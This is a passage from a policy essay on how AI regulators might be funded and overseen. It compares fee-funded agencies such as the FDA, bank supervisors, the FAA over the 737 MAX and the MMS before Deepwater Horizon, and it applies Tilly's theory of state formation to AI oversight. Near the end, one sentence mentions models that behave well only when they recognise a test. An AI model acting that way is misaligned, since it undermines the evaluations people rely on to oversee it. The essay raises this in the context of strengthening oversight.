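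Supporters can also appeal to the polluter-pays principle, under which whoever creates a risk should bear the cost of controlling it. Taxpayers did not ask for a model that could help make a biological weapon, so it seems fair for the developer to pay for checking it. But a levy based on revenue charges a careful developer as much as a reckless one with the same revenue. Charging by the hours that officials spend on each company would follow the principle more closely, but it would also give developers a reason to hide problems, because every incident they reported would add to their bill.

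Developers could pass the charge on to their customers. At 0.008 percent of revenue, it would add less than a cent to a 100-euro bill, so pass-through is a weak objection to a levy that only covers a regulator's costs. It is a much stronger objection to a token tax of 10 percent.

The objection that developers would relocate is also weak, at least against New York's levy, because the law applies to frontier models that are developed, deployed or operating in the state. A company that moved its offices to Texas would still owe its share if New Yorkers could use its model. To avoid the levy, it would have to withdraw the model from New York, which few companies would do to save a million dollars a year. A developer might withdraw its model to avoid the law's other duties, but that is an objection to the regulation rather than to how the state pays for it.

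Litigation is a more serious risk. Meta and TikTok had good lawyers and a reason to challenge the rules for an annual fee, and AI developers would have both too. The European court let the bills stand while the Commission corrected its procedure, but another court might suspend a charge or order a refund. A regulator with no other income would then need a reserve to pay its staff during the case. New York's law lets the Department recover its operating expenses but does not mention a reserve.

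## How have fee-funded and under-resourced regulators performed in other industries?

American drug companies have paid fees to their regulator since 1992, and national banks have paid for their own examiners since the nineteenth century. Economists have studied both industries statistically, but the evidence on aviation and offshore oil comes mostly from inquiries into disasters. Such an inquiry explains one failure in detail but cannot show how often the same arrangements worked.

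### Faster drug reviews

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug in the United States. By the early 1990s it had too few staff to keep up with applications, so in 1992 Congress let it charge the companies that applied. Olson's *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?* lists the application fee as $100,000 in 1993 and $233,000 in 1996, and credits the fee programme with a 50 percent increase in review speed.

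The fees could have sped up reviews by paying for more reviewers, or by making the FDA more eager to please the companies that paid it. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 applications that companies submitted between 1977 and 2000, including about fifteen years without fees. Reviews took 3.3 months less for every 100 people the FDA added. The amount of money for staff appeared to matter much more than its source.

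The FDA's review staff had also been growing rapidly for about five years before the fees began, because the agency was receiving more federal money, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003). Mark Fendrick, one of the researchers, advised anyone who wanted faster reviews to hire more reviewers, and anyone who worried about the companies' influence to find additional ways to pay those reviewers.

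The FDA's staff grew through most of the period, so the estimate may also include the effect of other changes in those years, such as better computers or better-prepared applications. It also measures only how quickly the FDA reviewed drugs, not how well.

### The deadlines that came with the money

The FDA accepted performance goals in return for the fees. At first it promised to decide most standard applications within 12 months and most urgent ones within six. The agency and the industry renegotiate these goals every five years, before Congress renews the law.

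Approvals then began to bunch up just before the deadlines. Insurance Journal's *Riskier Drugs Tied to Faster U.S. Approval, Industry Financing* (2008) reports a New England Journal of Medicine study that compared drugs approved shortly before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The pre-deadline drugs were 5.5 times more likely to be withdrawn from the market and 4.4 times more likely to receive a "black box" warning, which alerts doctors to very serious side effects.

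Haste is a more likely explanation than the difficulty of the drugs. Difficult drugs take longer to review, so the riskiest ones could pile up near the deadline even if reviewers never hurried, but drugs that missed the deadline had taken longer still and did not have the same problems afterwards. However, withdrawals are rare, so the ratio of 5.5 rests on a small number of drugs and could easily be too high or too low.

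The deadlines for drug review were part of the bargain over fees. By 2008 manufacturers were paying for more than half of the drug review budget, and they had a say in how quickly reviewers had to work. However, a deadline can make reviewers hurry no matter who pays them, and Congress could have imposed one on an agency funded entirely by taxes.

Wolfe (2014), in *Does $760m a year of industry funding affect the FDA's drug approval process?*, cites a study that found more black box warnings and safety withdrawals after the law changed. This is weaker evidence than the comparison around deadlines, because the FDA may have become quicker to issue warnings or better at finding side effects once patients were taking a drug.

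The largest drug companies receive faster FDA approvals, as they probably would if companies could buy favourable treatment. But Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, studied 766 new drugs and attributed the advantage mainly to the FDA's familiarity with companies that apply often, and to its preference for the earliest drugs for a disease. This is evidence against simple regulatory capture, though a reviewer who knows a company well may also ask it fewer hard questions.

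The FDA still relies on these fees. It charged about $4.3 million for a full application in fiscal 2025, and the current law runs until September 2027.

### Examiners paid by banks

The surplus at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency suggests that fees can give a bank supervisor a reliable income, but they might also make it reluctant to upset the banks.

Kisin and Manela (2014) studied this question for banking in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*. The main reason for concern is that an American bank can often change its supervisor by switching between a national and a state charter, so a bank that dislikes its examiners can take its fees to another agency.

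Washington Mutual, a savings bank that collapsed in 2008, paid between 12 and 15 percent of the budget of its supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision. A Senate subcommittee found in 2011 that the agency's examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank over five years, but the agency had not forced the bank to correct them. Congress abolished the agency. The fees may have made the agency's managers timid, but one case is not enough to prove this, and supervisors with other sources of income also failed to prevent the financial crisis.

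State-chartered banks offer a better comparison because state and federal examiners take turns inspecting many of them on a schedule fixed by law. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) compared how the two sets of examiners applied identical rules to the same bank, and found that federal examiners lowered its rating almost twice as often as state examiners did.

State agencies charge these banks for supervision, while the federal agencies in the rotation do not charge for their examinations, so fees could explain the result. But Agarwal and colleagues found more support for other explanations, including state examiners' concern for the local economy and their more limited resources. The study therefore shows that examiners' incentives matter, but not that fees caused the result.

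### What extra attention does for a bank

A regulator that sends more examiners to risky banks will appear to make banks riskier, because the banks with the most examiners will also have the most problems. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) gets around this by using the Federal Reserve's division of bank supervision into twelve regional districts. Records of how supervisors spend their time show that the largest banks in each district get extra attention.

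A bank with $20 billion in assets gets more of its supervisors' time if it is the largest in its district than if it is the tenth largest, for a reason that has little to do with its own condition. Hirtle and colleagues matched similar banks that differed in their size rank within their districts. They found that the banks with more attention held less risky loans, were less volatile and suffered less when the industry did badly, but did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits.

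In an earlier summary, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016) noted that shareholders in these banks bore less risk but earned correspondingly lower returns.

The matching may not remove every difference. The most prominent bank in a region might be cautious because its managers care about its local reputation, and it might have been just as cautious with fewer examiners. The study also measures supervisors' attention rather than their funding, so it cannot show whether the same hours would have done more or less good if the bank had paid for them.

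Bisetti (2017), in *The Value of Regulators as Monitors*, studied an unexpected reduction in the Federal Reserve's off-site monitoring of banks. The affected banks manipulated their reported earnings more, and the market value of their shares fell by 7 percent relative to book value. This suggests that shareholders had been getting a useful check on managers for free. If so, some companies may benefit from supervision even when they complain about its cost.

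### Boeing's employees and the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner design before airlines can use it. Congress funds the agency mostly from taxes on air travel. Manufacturers contribute in kind by paying the salaries of those of their employees whom the FAA authorises to do certification work on its behalf. The agency therefore does not need to employ a specialist in every part of every aircraft.

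Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Two crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, new software called MCAS pushed the plane's nose down after a faulty sensor reading.

The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020) found that Boeing had concealed crucial information from the FAA, its customers and pilots. It also saw a conflict of interest in having Boeing employees act for the FAA. According to Good Morning America's account of the findings, Boeing failed to classify MCAS as critical to safety and played down how new it was, to avoid closer scrutiny and more pilot training.

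A smaller case shows how the conflict worked. The MAX had an alert to warn pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but it did not work on many aircraft. Boeing decided to postpone the repair, and a Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed. Leaders of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee later wrote to the FAA, quoting its view that safety rules did not require the alert, but that once it was part of the approved design it had to work on every aircraft. They saw this mainly as a failure of accountability, because an employee with the FAA's authority had accepted aircraft that did not match the approved design.

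The FAA's technical experts also raised safety concerns, but the committee found that the agency's managers, under Boeing's influence, had rejected those concerns. A larger budget would let the FAA take back some of the work it delegates, but it would not stop managers from overruling their experts.

The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) quoted the inquiry's finding of "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Only the majority party's staff prepared the report. The FAA's administrator, Stephen Dickson, had earlier denied that the certification system was broken, though he agreed that it could improve. He had a reasonable point, since the FAA relied on manufacturers' employees for certification work for decades while American air travel became very safe. An inquiry into two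 Boeing 737 MAX crashes cannot show how many faults those employees caught.

After the two 737 MAX crashes, the FAA took over the final check of each new MAX and the issuing of its airworthiness certificate. In September 2025 it began to let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, with FAA inspectors and Boeing staff doing the work in alternate weeks. Assessors embedded at AI developers are at least outsiders, whereas Boeing's certifiers are its own employees and may hope for promotion there.

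### A rich agency with 55 inspectors

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased the American seabed to oil companies, collected the government's royalties on oil and gas, and regulated offshore drilling. It had about 1,600 employees. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and releasing about 4.9 million barrels of oil.

The case directly tests whether collecting revenue also gives an agency the ability to inspect. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, or one for every 54, according to the OCS Safety Oversight Board's *Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar* (2010). On the Pacific coast, it had five inspectors for 23 facilities. The agency's staff had shrunk by 36 percent since 1983, while leasing had increased by 200 percent since 1982 and oil production by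 185 percent.

The government could easily have paid for more inspectors. At $250,000 each, the figure assumed earlier for a government auditor, 55 inspectors cost less than $14 million a year. A single lease sale in June 2012, after the disaster, attracted high bids of $1.7 billion, enough to employ them for more than 120 years. But most of the oil revenue went to the Treasury, and Congress decided how much the agency could spend.

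The inspectors also lacked training. The agency had no certification programme for them, so it tended to hire people with experience, usually from oil companies. Almost half of the inspectors who answered a survey thought their training was insufficient, and some relied on company representatives to explain the equipment they had come to inspect. In 2009, inspectors worked alone on 41 percent of inspections.

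Many inspectors had friends or relatives in the industry. One arrived at a facility to find that the company had flown in his brother to deal with him, and he refused to inspect it while his brother was there. Workers told inspectors that a citation would cost them a bonus or a job. Companies also looked for a sympathetic engineer. During the suspension of drilling after the disaster, one operator asked a district office for special permission. The office told it to wait, and it then got approval from another office. Officials eventually told it not to drill.

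Fines did little to compensate for this. The maximum fine was $35,000 per violation per day, while many operators spent $500,000 to $1 million a day to run a facility. Inspectors issued 2,298 citations in 2009, but the agency sent only 87 to its penalty process. It collected $919,000 that year, about what a larger facility would lose by closing for one day.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which President Obama appointed, concluded in 2011 that better management by BP, Halliburton and Transocean could have prevented the blowout, but it also blamed the government. Its co-chairman Bob Graham told reporters that regulators had been "consistently outmatched" (KUNC 2011). The commission wanted the safety regulator to pay enough to attract first-rate technical staff.

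### Did the royalties cause the neglect?

The commission thought the agency's design had been flawed from the start. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the commission's view that the MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", because the agency earned revenue from the wells whose safety it was supposed to oversee.

Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* makes the best case against this explanation. The revenue staff were mostly accountants and business specialists in Colorado, while the engineers and inspectors worked near the Gulf. The two groups had so little contact that the revenue staff struggled to get production data from the offshore staff. Revenue targets were therefore unlikely to affect how inspectors did their work on the rigs.

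The agency's best-known scandal also involved its revenue collection. Some employees who collected the government's royalties in the form of oil and gas had taken gifts from companies, and two had sexual relationships with people in the industry. *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) reports Carrigan's argument that this misconduct mostly occurred outside the regulatory offices.

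Carrigan puts more of the responsibility on elected politicians. Agency staff testified at 22 congressional hearings that dealt substantially with regulation between 1982 and 1995, but at only one between 1996 and 2009, compared with 20 about revenue in the later period. A 1995 law also waived royalties on many new deep-water leases to encourage drilling. Congress would probably not have given up so much revenue if the desire to raise it had been driving policy.

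Carrigan (2014), in *Captured by Disaster?*, discusses the Minerals Management Service as a possible case of regulatory capture. The label is difficult to apply because voters also wanted more drilling, and an agency that responds to the public can look much like one captured by industry. In a Gallup poll in March 2010, a month before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, more people prioritized energy production over the environment than the reverse.

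Still, Carrigan's evidence clears the royalty collectors more convincingly than it clears the regulators. Oil companies could influence inspections without going through the revenue office. Inspectors reported that companies pressured them, and a district manager could cancel a citation without giving the inspector any effective way to object.

### Why the MMS was unlike the excise

The MMS did not even collect royalties well. Between 1986 and 2009, congressional auditors wrote 34 reports on its revenue collection and only seven on its management of offshore drilling. Much of the criticism was that the government was not receiving all it was owed. This attention led to repeated proposals to reorganise revenue collection, but it did not lead anyone to check how many inspectors the agency had.

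A comparison with the English excise suggests why, though Carrigan does not draw this inference. An excise officer had to measure the beer because the tax depended on its quantity. Royalties depended on the quantity and value of the oil and gas a company produced. A royalty collector could get both figures right without knowing anything about the blowout preventer, the seabed device meant to seal a well in an emergency.

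Collecting a tax probably builds a government's ability to inspect only when both tasks depend on the same facts. Officials who collect a levy on AI developers' revenue or computing power would not learn from it whether a model's safeguards work.

### What happened after the spill

By the end of 2011, the government had split the MMS into three agencies, one to collect revenue, one to lease the seabed and one to enforce safety. The administration also asked for an additional $91 million for 2011, including $25 million from new inspection fees. Extra funding was a more direct remedy than reorganization because it could pay for inspectors under any agency structure.

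Carrigan thinks the break-up was largely symbolic. The leasing and safety bureaus stayed in the same New Orleans office and used the same computer system, and a task force identified 49 points at which they still depended on each other. In a later book, Carrigan argues that an agency with several missions can sometimes do better than separate agencies.

The Trump administration reunited the two offshore bureaus in July 2026. Critics say this reverses key reforms made after the disaster (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Senior lawmakers had asked for an investigation days earlier (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). If Carrigan is right that separating the bureaus changed little, the merger may also change less than its critics fear.

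The movement of staff between government and industry may be harder to fix. In 2010 the new regulator barred inspectors from inspecting their former employers, according to Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010). That rule does not cover officials who leave for industry. *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* (Patteson, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Matt Giacona, the acting director of the Marine Minerals Administration, was preparing to leave for Halliburton, one of the three companies whose mistakes the national commission blamed for the blowout. Nothing in the report suggests that he did the company any favours in office, but officials who hope for such a job have a reason to stay on good terms with the industry.

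### How much, who pays and who decides

The amount of funding has the clearest effect. FDA reviews were faster when the agency had more staff, and banks that received more attention from supervisors were safer. The banking result is more useful for judging a safety regulator because it concerns risk and does not rely on changes over time. Neither study shows how many inspectors would have been enough in the Gulf, but one inspector for every 54 facilities left little time for each.

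The effect of the funding source is less certain. A company has more influence over a regulator if it can take its fees elsewhere, as a bank can by changing its charter, or if it helps renegotiate the terms every few years, as drug companies do. Drug companies cannot choose a regulator other than the FDA, which may be one reason the source of the agency's money appeared to matter so little for review times. A levy on AI developers would give them less influence if the law fixed the formula and did not let them choose their regulator.

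Who controls a regulator's work can matter even when the industry pays no levy. The FAA ran mainly on taxes, yet Boeing's employees did part of the agency's work, and FAA managers overruled their own experts. The Minerals Management Service answered to a Congress that cared more about production and royalties than about safety. In both agencies, better funding would have helped only if somebody had also protected the staff who found problems.

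The national commission on Deepwater Horizon treated who pays for oversight and who controls it as separate matters. It wanted the safety regulator to have political autonomy, and PI Process Instrumentation quotes the argument made at the time that the industry, "and not the American taxpayer", should pay for oversight. An oil company can pay for an inspector without choosing the inspector, the sites to be inspected or what the inspector may report.

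## What does the European precedent predict for AI regulators, and where does the comparison fail?

Tilly's account of Europe implies that AI regulators' budgets should rise after a shock and stay up. A small staff should be able to collect money from a few rich companies, and those companies should want something in return. Regulators that depend on developers' voluntary help should answer less to the public. These predictions are inferences, because Tilly wrote about kings and generals, but events in the next few years could prove any of them wrong.

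A few writers have connected state formation with AI, mostly to answer other questions. *Generative AI-Making and State-Making* (Wang, 2025) studies how rivalry over AI changes governments. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is about what happens when governments no longer need their citizens. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) compares a register of AI models with the land registers that early states drew up in order to tax. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) mentions Tilly only in passing, but it covers how governments and AI companies strengthen or weaken each other, which bears on the bargaining he described.

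### Budgets after a shock

In the ratchet effect, state revenue and spending jump during a war and don't fall back to their prewar level afterwards. For an AI regulator, the closest equivalent to a war is a serious incident, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face.

Some evidence supports the first half. After the summer's incidents, Britain announced more money for AISI, and the sponsor of the American bill called for a much larger testing centre. But Congress had kept that centre's budget flat while the models improved enormously. Incidents apparently frighten legislators more than steady progress in AI does.

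It is too early to test the second half, but the ratchet may be weaker than Europe's because an AI incident leaves no debt to service, as kings' wars did. Something else, such as permanent staff or duties written into law, would have to keep a regulator's budget up. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026) argues that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect, which would help sustain the budget. The American offshore oil regulator's staff, however, shrank while the industry grew.

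AISI's budget offers a fair test of the prediction. If Britain goes several years without another big incident and the budget falls back, after inflation, to its level before the increase, the prediction has failed. Even if the ratchet holds, the budget may not keep up with AISI's work. If AISI has the same money in 2030 but three times as many models to examine, it will have a third as much to spend on each.

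### Charging a few rich companies

In Tilly's account, rich trading countries were cheap to tax, and a handful of frontier AI developers should be even cheaper to monitor. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies each to email the government once every few months.

Billing those companies would take hardly any more work. If New York's new office cost $5 million a year, a full-time billing officer at $250,000 would account for 5 percent of it and would have very little to do. New York cannot charge companies before 2027, so the evidence so far is from Europe. The Commission collects its fee from large online platforms without a large collection staff, but it has had to defend its method in court, so most of the cost of charging rich companies may be legal fees.

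The prediction would fail if New York needed a large staff to work out who owed what, or if the number of payers multiplied. The second is quite possible, because training is getting cheaper. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, which would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. New York's law also has fixed thresholds for computing and revenue. If dangerous models become cheap to train, the state may keep collecting easily from five large companies while other developers own the models it should worry about.

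A government also learns little about an industry from a tax that is easy to collect, so if it wants to know more, it has to ask. Hadfield, with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, proposed in 2023 that developers be required to register their most advanced models before deploying them in a country. They would tell the government in confidence how much computing and data they had used, where the data came from, what tests they had run and what risks they knew of. They would not have to pass any test. Hadfield hopes that the staff who read these disclosures would become the "seed crystal" of any later regulator. Tilly's tax offices did something close to this for the state, though they also collected taxes. New York would need to require much more information in its statement to have the same effect.

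### What the payers will want

In Tilly's account, the people who paid European rulers could restrain them through courts and assemblies, or by withdrawing credit or expertise. AI developers can likewise sue, lobby legislators, and stop helping officials understand the technology.

If the precedent holds, developers that pay a levy will press for a published formula, a cap, deadlines for the regulator's decisions, or a formal say in its work. American drug companies got deadlines, and Meta and TikTok won a court ruling that required the European Commission to redo its method. New York's legislators dropped outside audits and added a levy, but there is no evidence that anyone traded one for the other.

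Companies can also win concessions without paying anything. Singh and Reuel list lobbying, the threat to relocate, and a country's dependence on the industry for jobs. A concession in New York would therefore prove little by itself, but New York can be compared with California, which has a similar law and no levy. If developers win much the same changes in both states, paying has gained them nothing extra. If only New York gives them a formal voice in the regulator's budget or workload, the prediction is better supported.

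Some concessions, such as letting a developer see how the office spends its money, would benefit the public, but a limit on the hours officials could spend on that developer would not. The bargaining would also involve different parties than it did in Europe, where the villagers who resisted conscription and taxes were also the people the state governed. Under a levy on developers, a few companies would pay, and the people exposed to the risk would be mostly absent from the negotiation unless legislators spoke for them.

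### Help from developers

Tilly's client states got their weapons from abroad without bargaining at home, and their armies became too powerful to control. An AI evaluator that gets its computing and access from developers also avoids a bargain, because it needs less money from a legislature. But the foreign suppliers wanted strong armies, while a developer does not necessarily want a strong evaluator. The evaluator is therefore more likely to become too weak to oversee the developer than too powerful to control.

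The European precedent therefore predicts that evaluators who depend on voluntary help will mostly examine what developers offer them, and will lose access when their findings damage the developer. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's study and withheld one model from AISI before release, but it also gave METR more access after METR publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence. That counts against the prediction that evaluators lose access over damaging findings, at least when their criticism causes a company only some embarrassment.

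A better test would come if an evaluator published a finding that forced a developer to delay an important product. If the evaluator kept its access afterwards, that would count against the prediction. The EU provides another test, because a developer cannot withdraw the access and computing that the Commission orders it to supply. If the Commission's evaluations are no more thorough than AISI's, the legal right to access matters less than the precedent suggests.

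### Five differences between a king and a regulator

One objection to the comparison is that a modern regulator belongs to a state that already has a tax service. The best reply comes from Hadfield's history, in which states that had taxed people for centuries still had to build new registers for cars, medical devices, pesticides and shares, because a list of taxpayers doesn't show which pesticides are on sale. Even rich states, then, seem to have to build capacity separately in each field. But those registers served regulation more than revenue, so they don't show that states build capacity through taxation.

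A weak regulator, unlike a weak European state, faces no threat of conquest. According to Tilly, each large war in Europe generally left fewer states than had entered it, but an AI office that never tests a model can survive for decades. Legislatures sometimes abolish a failed regulator, but only after a disaster. Congress abolished Washington Mutual's supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, after the bank had collapsed.

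Strong institutions could also spread by imitation, without conquest. Tilly quotes the political scientist George Modelski on Peter the Great, who rebuilt Russia on Dutch examples. Governments have imitated each other on AI too, and several set up safety institutes within a few years. But a government can copy an institute's name more easily than its budget, as the gap between the British and American budgets shows. The lack of selection among regulators probably weakens the comparison more than any other difference, because it removes the main reason to expect strong regulators to become common. Even in Europe selection was slow, since many small states survived for centuries.

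Safety audits bring in no revenue, while excise officers brought in many times what they cost, but this difference weakens the comparison less than it first appears to. Like most courts and police forces, armies brought in little revenue, apart from plunder. Kings paid for them out of taxes because they badly wanted what armies could do. An AI inspectorate is more like the army than the excise, so it needs somebody in power who wants safe AI as much as Louis XIV wanted to win wars, which is a demanding condition.

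Many developers are outside the regulator's territory. Denmark could tax foreign ships because they had to pass its customs officers. Hadfield proposes a similar checkpoint for AI, in which businesses that buy a model or its services would have to check that the model was registered, as employers check that a foreign worker has permission to work. Developers anywhere in the world would then have to register to sell to those businesses. The government could also suspend a registration, and law-abiding buyers would then have to stop using the model.

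Registration suits models that companies sell. It is weaker for a model whose weights anyone can download, because there may be no seller to stop. Hadfield leaves open how registration should work when a business runs such a model internally. Registration also does nothing about a foreign developer that keeps its best model for its own researchers. Winter and Bullock expect Europe to learn less than the United States about the most advanced systems because most of the companies that build them are American.

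European states formed over centuries, whereas AI changes in months. Governments can move faster than that history suggests, as AISI's quick growth shows. But the English excise took forty years to stop relying on private contractors. Winter and Bullock argue that recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and drafting good legal powers take years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will probably be too late.

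If they are right, the ratchet is a poor way to get a regulator even if it works as predicted. Kings could lose a war, learn from it and build a better tax office before the next one, as Prussia's did after 1806. A government that responds to each AI incident may always be equipped for the previous generation of models, and it might not get a second chance after the worst kind of incident. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend heavily on capacity now and regulate lightly until they know more. Tilly's kings did nearly the opposite, building capacity only when they were desperate.

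### Is rivalry over AI a kind of war?

Governments do compete over AI, and some describe the competition in terms that would have been familiar in seventeenth-century Europe. Wang makes the fullest attempt to treat this competition as a new case of state formation. He accepts that Tilly's specific claim about war is too European and too focused on fighting, so he sets it aside and keeps the broader idea that lasting pressure from outside makes governments build capacity at home.

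Wang expects governments to build more capacity when the rivalry over AI looks sharper, because leaders who see AI as a race their country might lose agree to spend more on it. The spending should strengthen four kinds of capacity: extractive capacity to gather money and data, coercive capacity to direct or restrict companies, delivery capacity to provide things like research networks and training, and informational capacity to collect the facts needed for good decisions.

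Wang compares the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore, using official statements, laws and new institutions since 2017. The United States sees China as a dangerous challenger, and Wang rates the American effort the strongest. The country restricted exports of advanced chips and backed Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and others to invest $500 billion in computing. France fears falling behind both superpowers, and President Macron announced a €109 billion investment plan. Brazil has no serious rival nearby, started late and planned to spend about $4 billion. Singapore is tiny, but its leaders describe AI as a matter of national survival, and it did more than its size would suggest.

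The pattern fits the theory, but the comparison is not a strong test of it. Wang chose four countries that had all strengthened their capacity, so he cannot show what happens where leaders see no race. The United States is also far richer than Brazil and would probably spend more on AI anyway. Singapore is the most persuasive of the four because neither size nor great-power ambition explains its effort. It is also doubtful that Stargate counts as extraction, since Tilly's kings took money from merchants, whereas Stargate is mostly companies investing in their own industry with the government's encouragement.

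The information column in Wang's comparison is the most interesting one for oversight. He rates all four countries as strong there, including Brazil, where pressure from rivalry was weakest. He suggests that gathering information takes fewer resources than the other three capacities. If so, the capacity closest to oversight depends least on rivalry.

Some of what the four governments built involves checking AI. France created INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security, in 2025, and Singapore launched AI Verify, a scheme for testing and transparency, in 2023. Brazil planned a centre for algorithmic transparency. But these efforts are a small part of the whole, most of which went into chips, computing, research, training and help for local companies. Wang's table of American informational bodies lists councils and offices that advise the government but omits the government's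 testing centre.

Rivalry can also work against oversight. Wang expects a state that has reorganised itself for the race to favour whatever helps it compete. Singh and Reuel describe how governments may give domestic developers looser rules, shield them from competition law and promote them as national champions. Macron personally helped arrange a partnership between the French developer Mistral and the chipmaker Nvidia. A president who has done that will not welcome an inspector's finding that the company's model is unsafe. Kulveit and colleagues add that competition pushes governments to hand more of their own work to AI, because a country that keeps relying on people may fall behind.

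Still, Tilly's kings did not set out to build courts or accounting offices, and rivalry between governments could likewise produce oversight as a by-product, even if they are racing for other reasons. Washington, for example, developed export controls mainly against China, then used them in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models. But the power to stop a company hardly gives a government the ability to examine one, so it can become much better at coercing developers without learning anything about whether their models are safe. Winter and Bullock also worry about a dispute in which the Department of War appeared to use powers meant for foreign enemies to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation.

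Rivalry is most likely to produce real oversight where security officials and safety inspectors need the same facts. Both want to know whether a model can find holes in computer systems or help to design a biological weapon, and whether a foreign government could steal its weights. They share less interest in whether a developer kept its promises or whether a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. If rivalry now plays the role that war played in Europe, public money for testing should grow fastest in the countries that feel most threatened, and it should grow for questions about promises and behaviour as well as for those about security. So far the United States counts against this prediction, because it has perhaps the strongest sense of rivalry of any democracy but one of the smaller testing budgets.

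### Governments that live on AI revenue

Tilly's bargain depended on rulers needing something from the people they ruled, and several writers fear that AI will end that need. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares the future to rentier states, which live on oil or minerals instead of taxing their citizens. A government that gets its money from workers has a reason to pay for schools, roads and honest courts, because they make workers more productive. If AI does most of the work and AI companies pay most of the tax, that reason disappears.

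Kulveit and colleagues build the same argument partly on Tilly's 1990 book. They say governments are attentive to citizens mainly because they depend on them, and that this dependence matters more than elections may suggest. Besides taxes, governments need soldiers and police, who can refuse an order, and officials and judges, who can use their discretion. AI could replace all of these people. Citizens might then keep the vote and live comfortably while losing influence over what the government does.

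The evidence from oil is too weak to support these arguments. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner review decades of research on whether oil harms democracy. They concede that most published studies find that it does, but show that the studies use incompatible definitions and methods. In their own analysis, the harm is almost entirely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Oil producers in Latin America, including Mexico, became democratic, as did Indonesia, and in some places oil money may have helped new democracies last.

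Even among the autocracies, oil did not determine how people lived. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. The two countries had similar resource income per person, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Irwin and colleagues, who propose the token tax, are therefore wrong to list Oman among countries where most people live in abject poverty. Eibl and Hertog think rulers share the money when they fear a revolt.

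AI revenue may not behave like oil revenue either. Oil stays in the ground until somebody pumps it, whereas an AI developer has to keep spending to stay ahead of its competitors, and competition could leave little profit to tax. That would make the resource curse less likely. But Smith and Waldner's findings address only part of the argument, because every oil state in their data still needed people for its army, police and administration. If AI replaced those people too, a government would depend on its population less than any oil state has, and there is no evidence about how such a government would behave because none has existed.

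Losing independence from a few companies is a nearer danger than losing independence from citizens, and it matters more for regulators. According to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026), the Financial Times reported in July that Sam Altman had floated the idea of leading AI companies giving American sovereign funds 5 percent of their shares. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) found that President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were both interested in public stakes, for very different reasons.

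A public stake would let citizens share in the profits. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, notes that it also raises the question of regulatory conflicts. Suppose the government owned 5 percent of a developer worth $1 trillion. If a safety order cut the company's value by a tenth, the government would lose $5 billion, which is 500 times the testing centre's annual budget. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies may partly be seeking insurance against regulation. Giving up a share of the company would be a larger concession than paying any levy, and the company could get a larger concession from the government in return.

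A levy that only covers a regulator's costs does not create the same conflict, because the regulator gets no more money when the company does well. A tax on AI revenue falls in between, because the treasury would gain from the industry's growth but inspectors in a separate agency might hardly notice. The oil regulator's royalty collectors similarly had little contact with its inspectors.

No rich country is close to depending on AI companies for revenue yet. Drago and Laine report that taxes on companies of every kind made up 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, compared with about 30 percent from oil alone in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. They credit Norway's good management of its oil to a democracy and a civil service that were already strong when the oil was found. If they are right, governments should build independent AI regulators before they come to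 depend on the industry's revenue.
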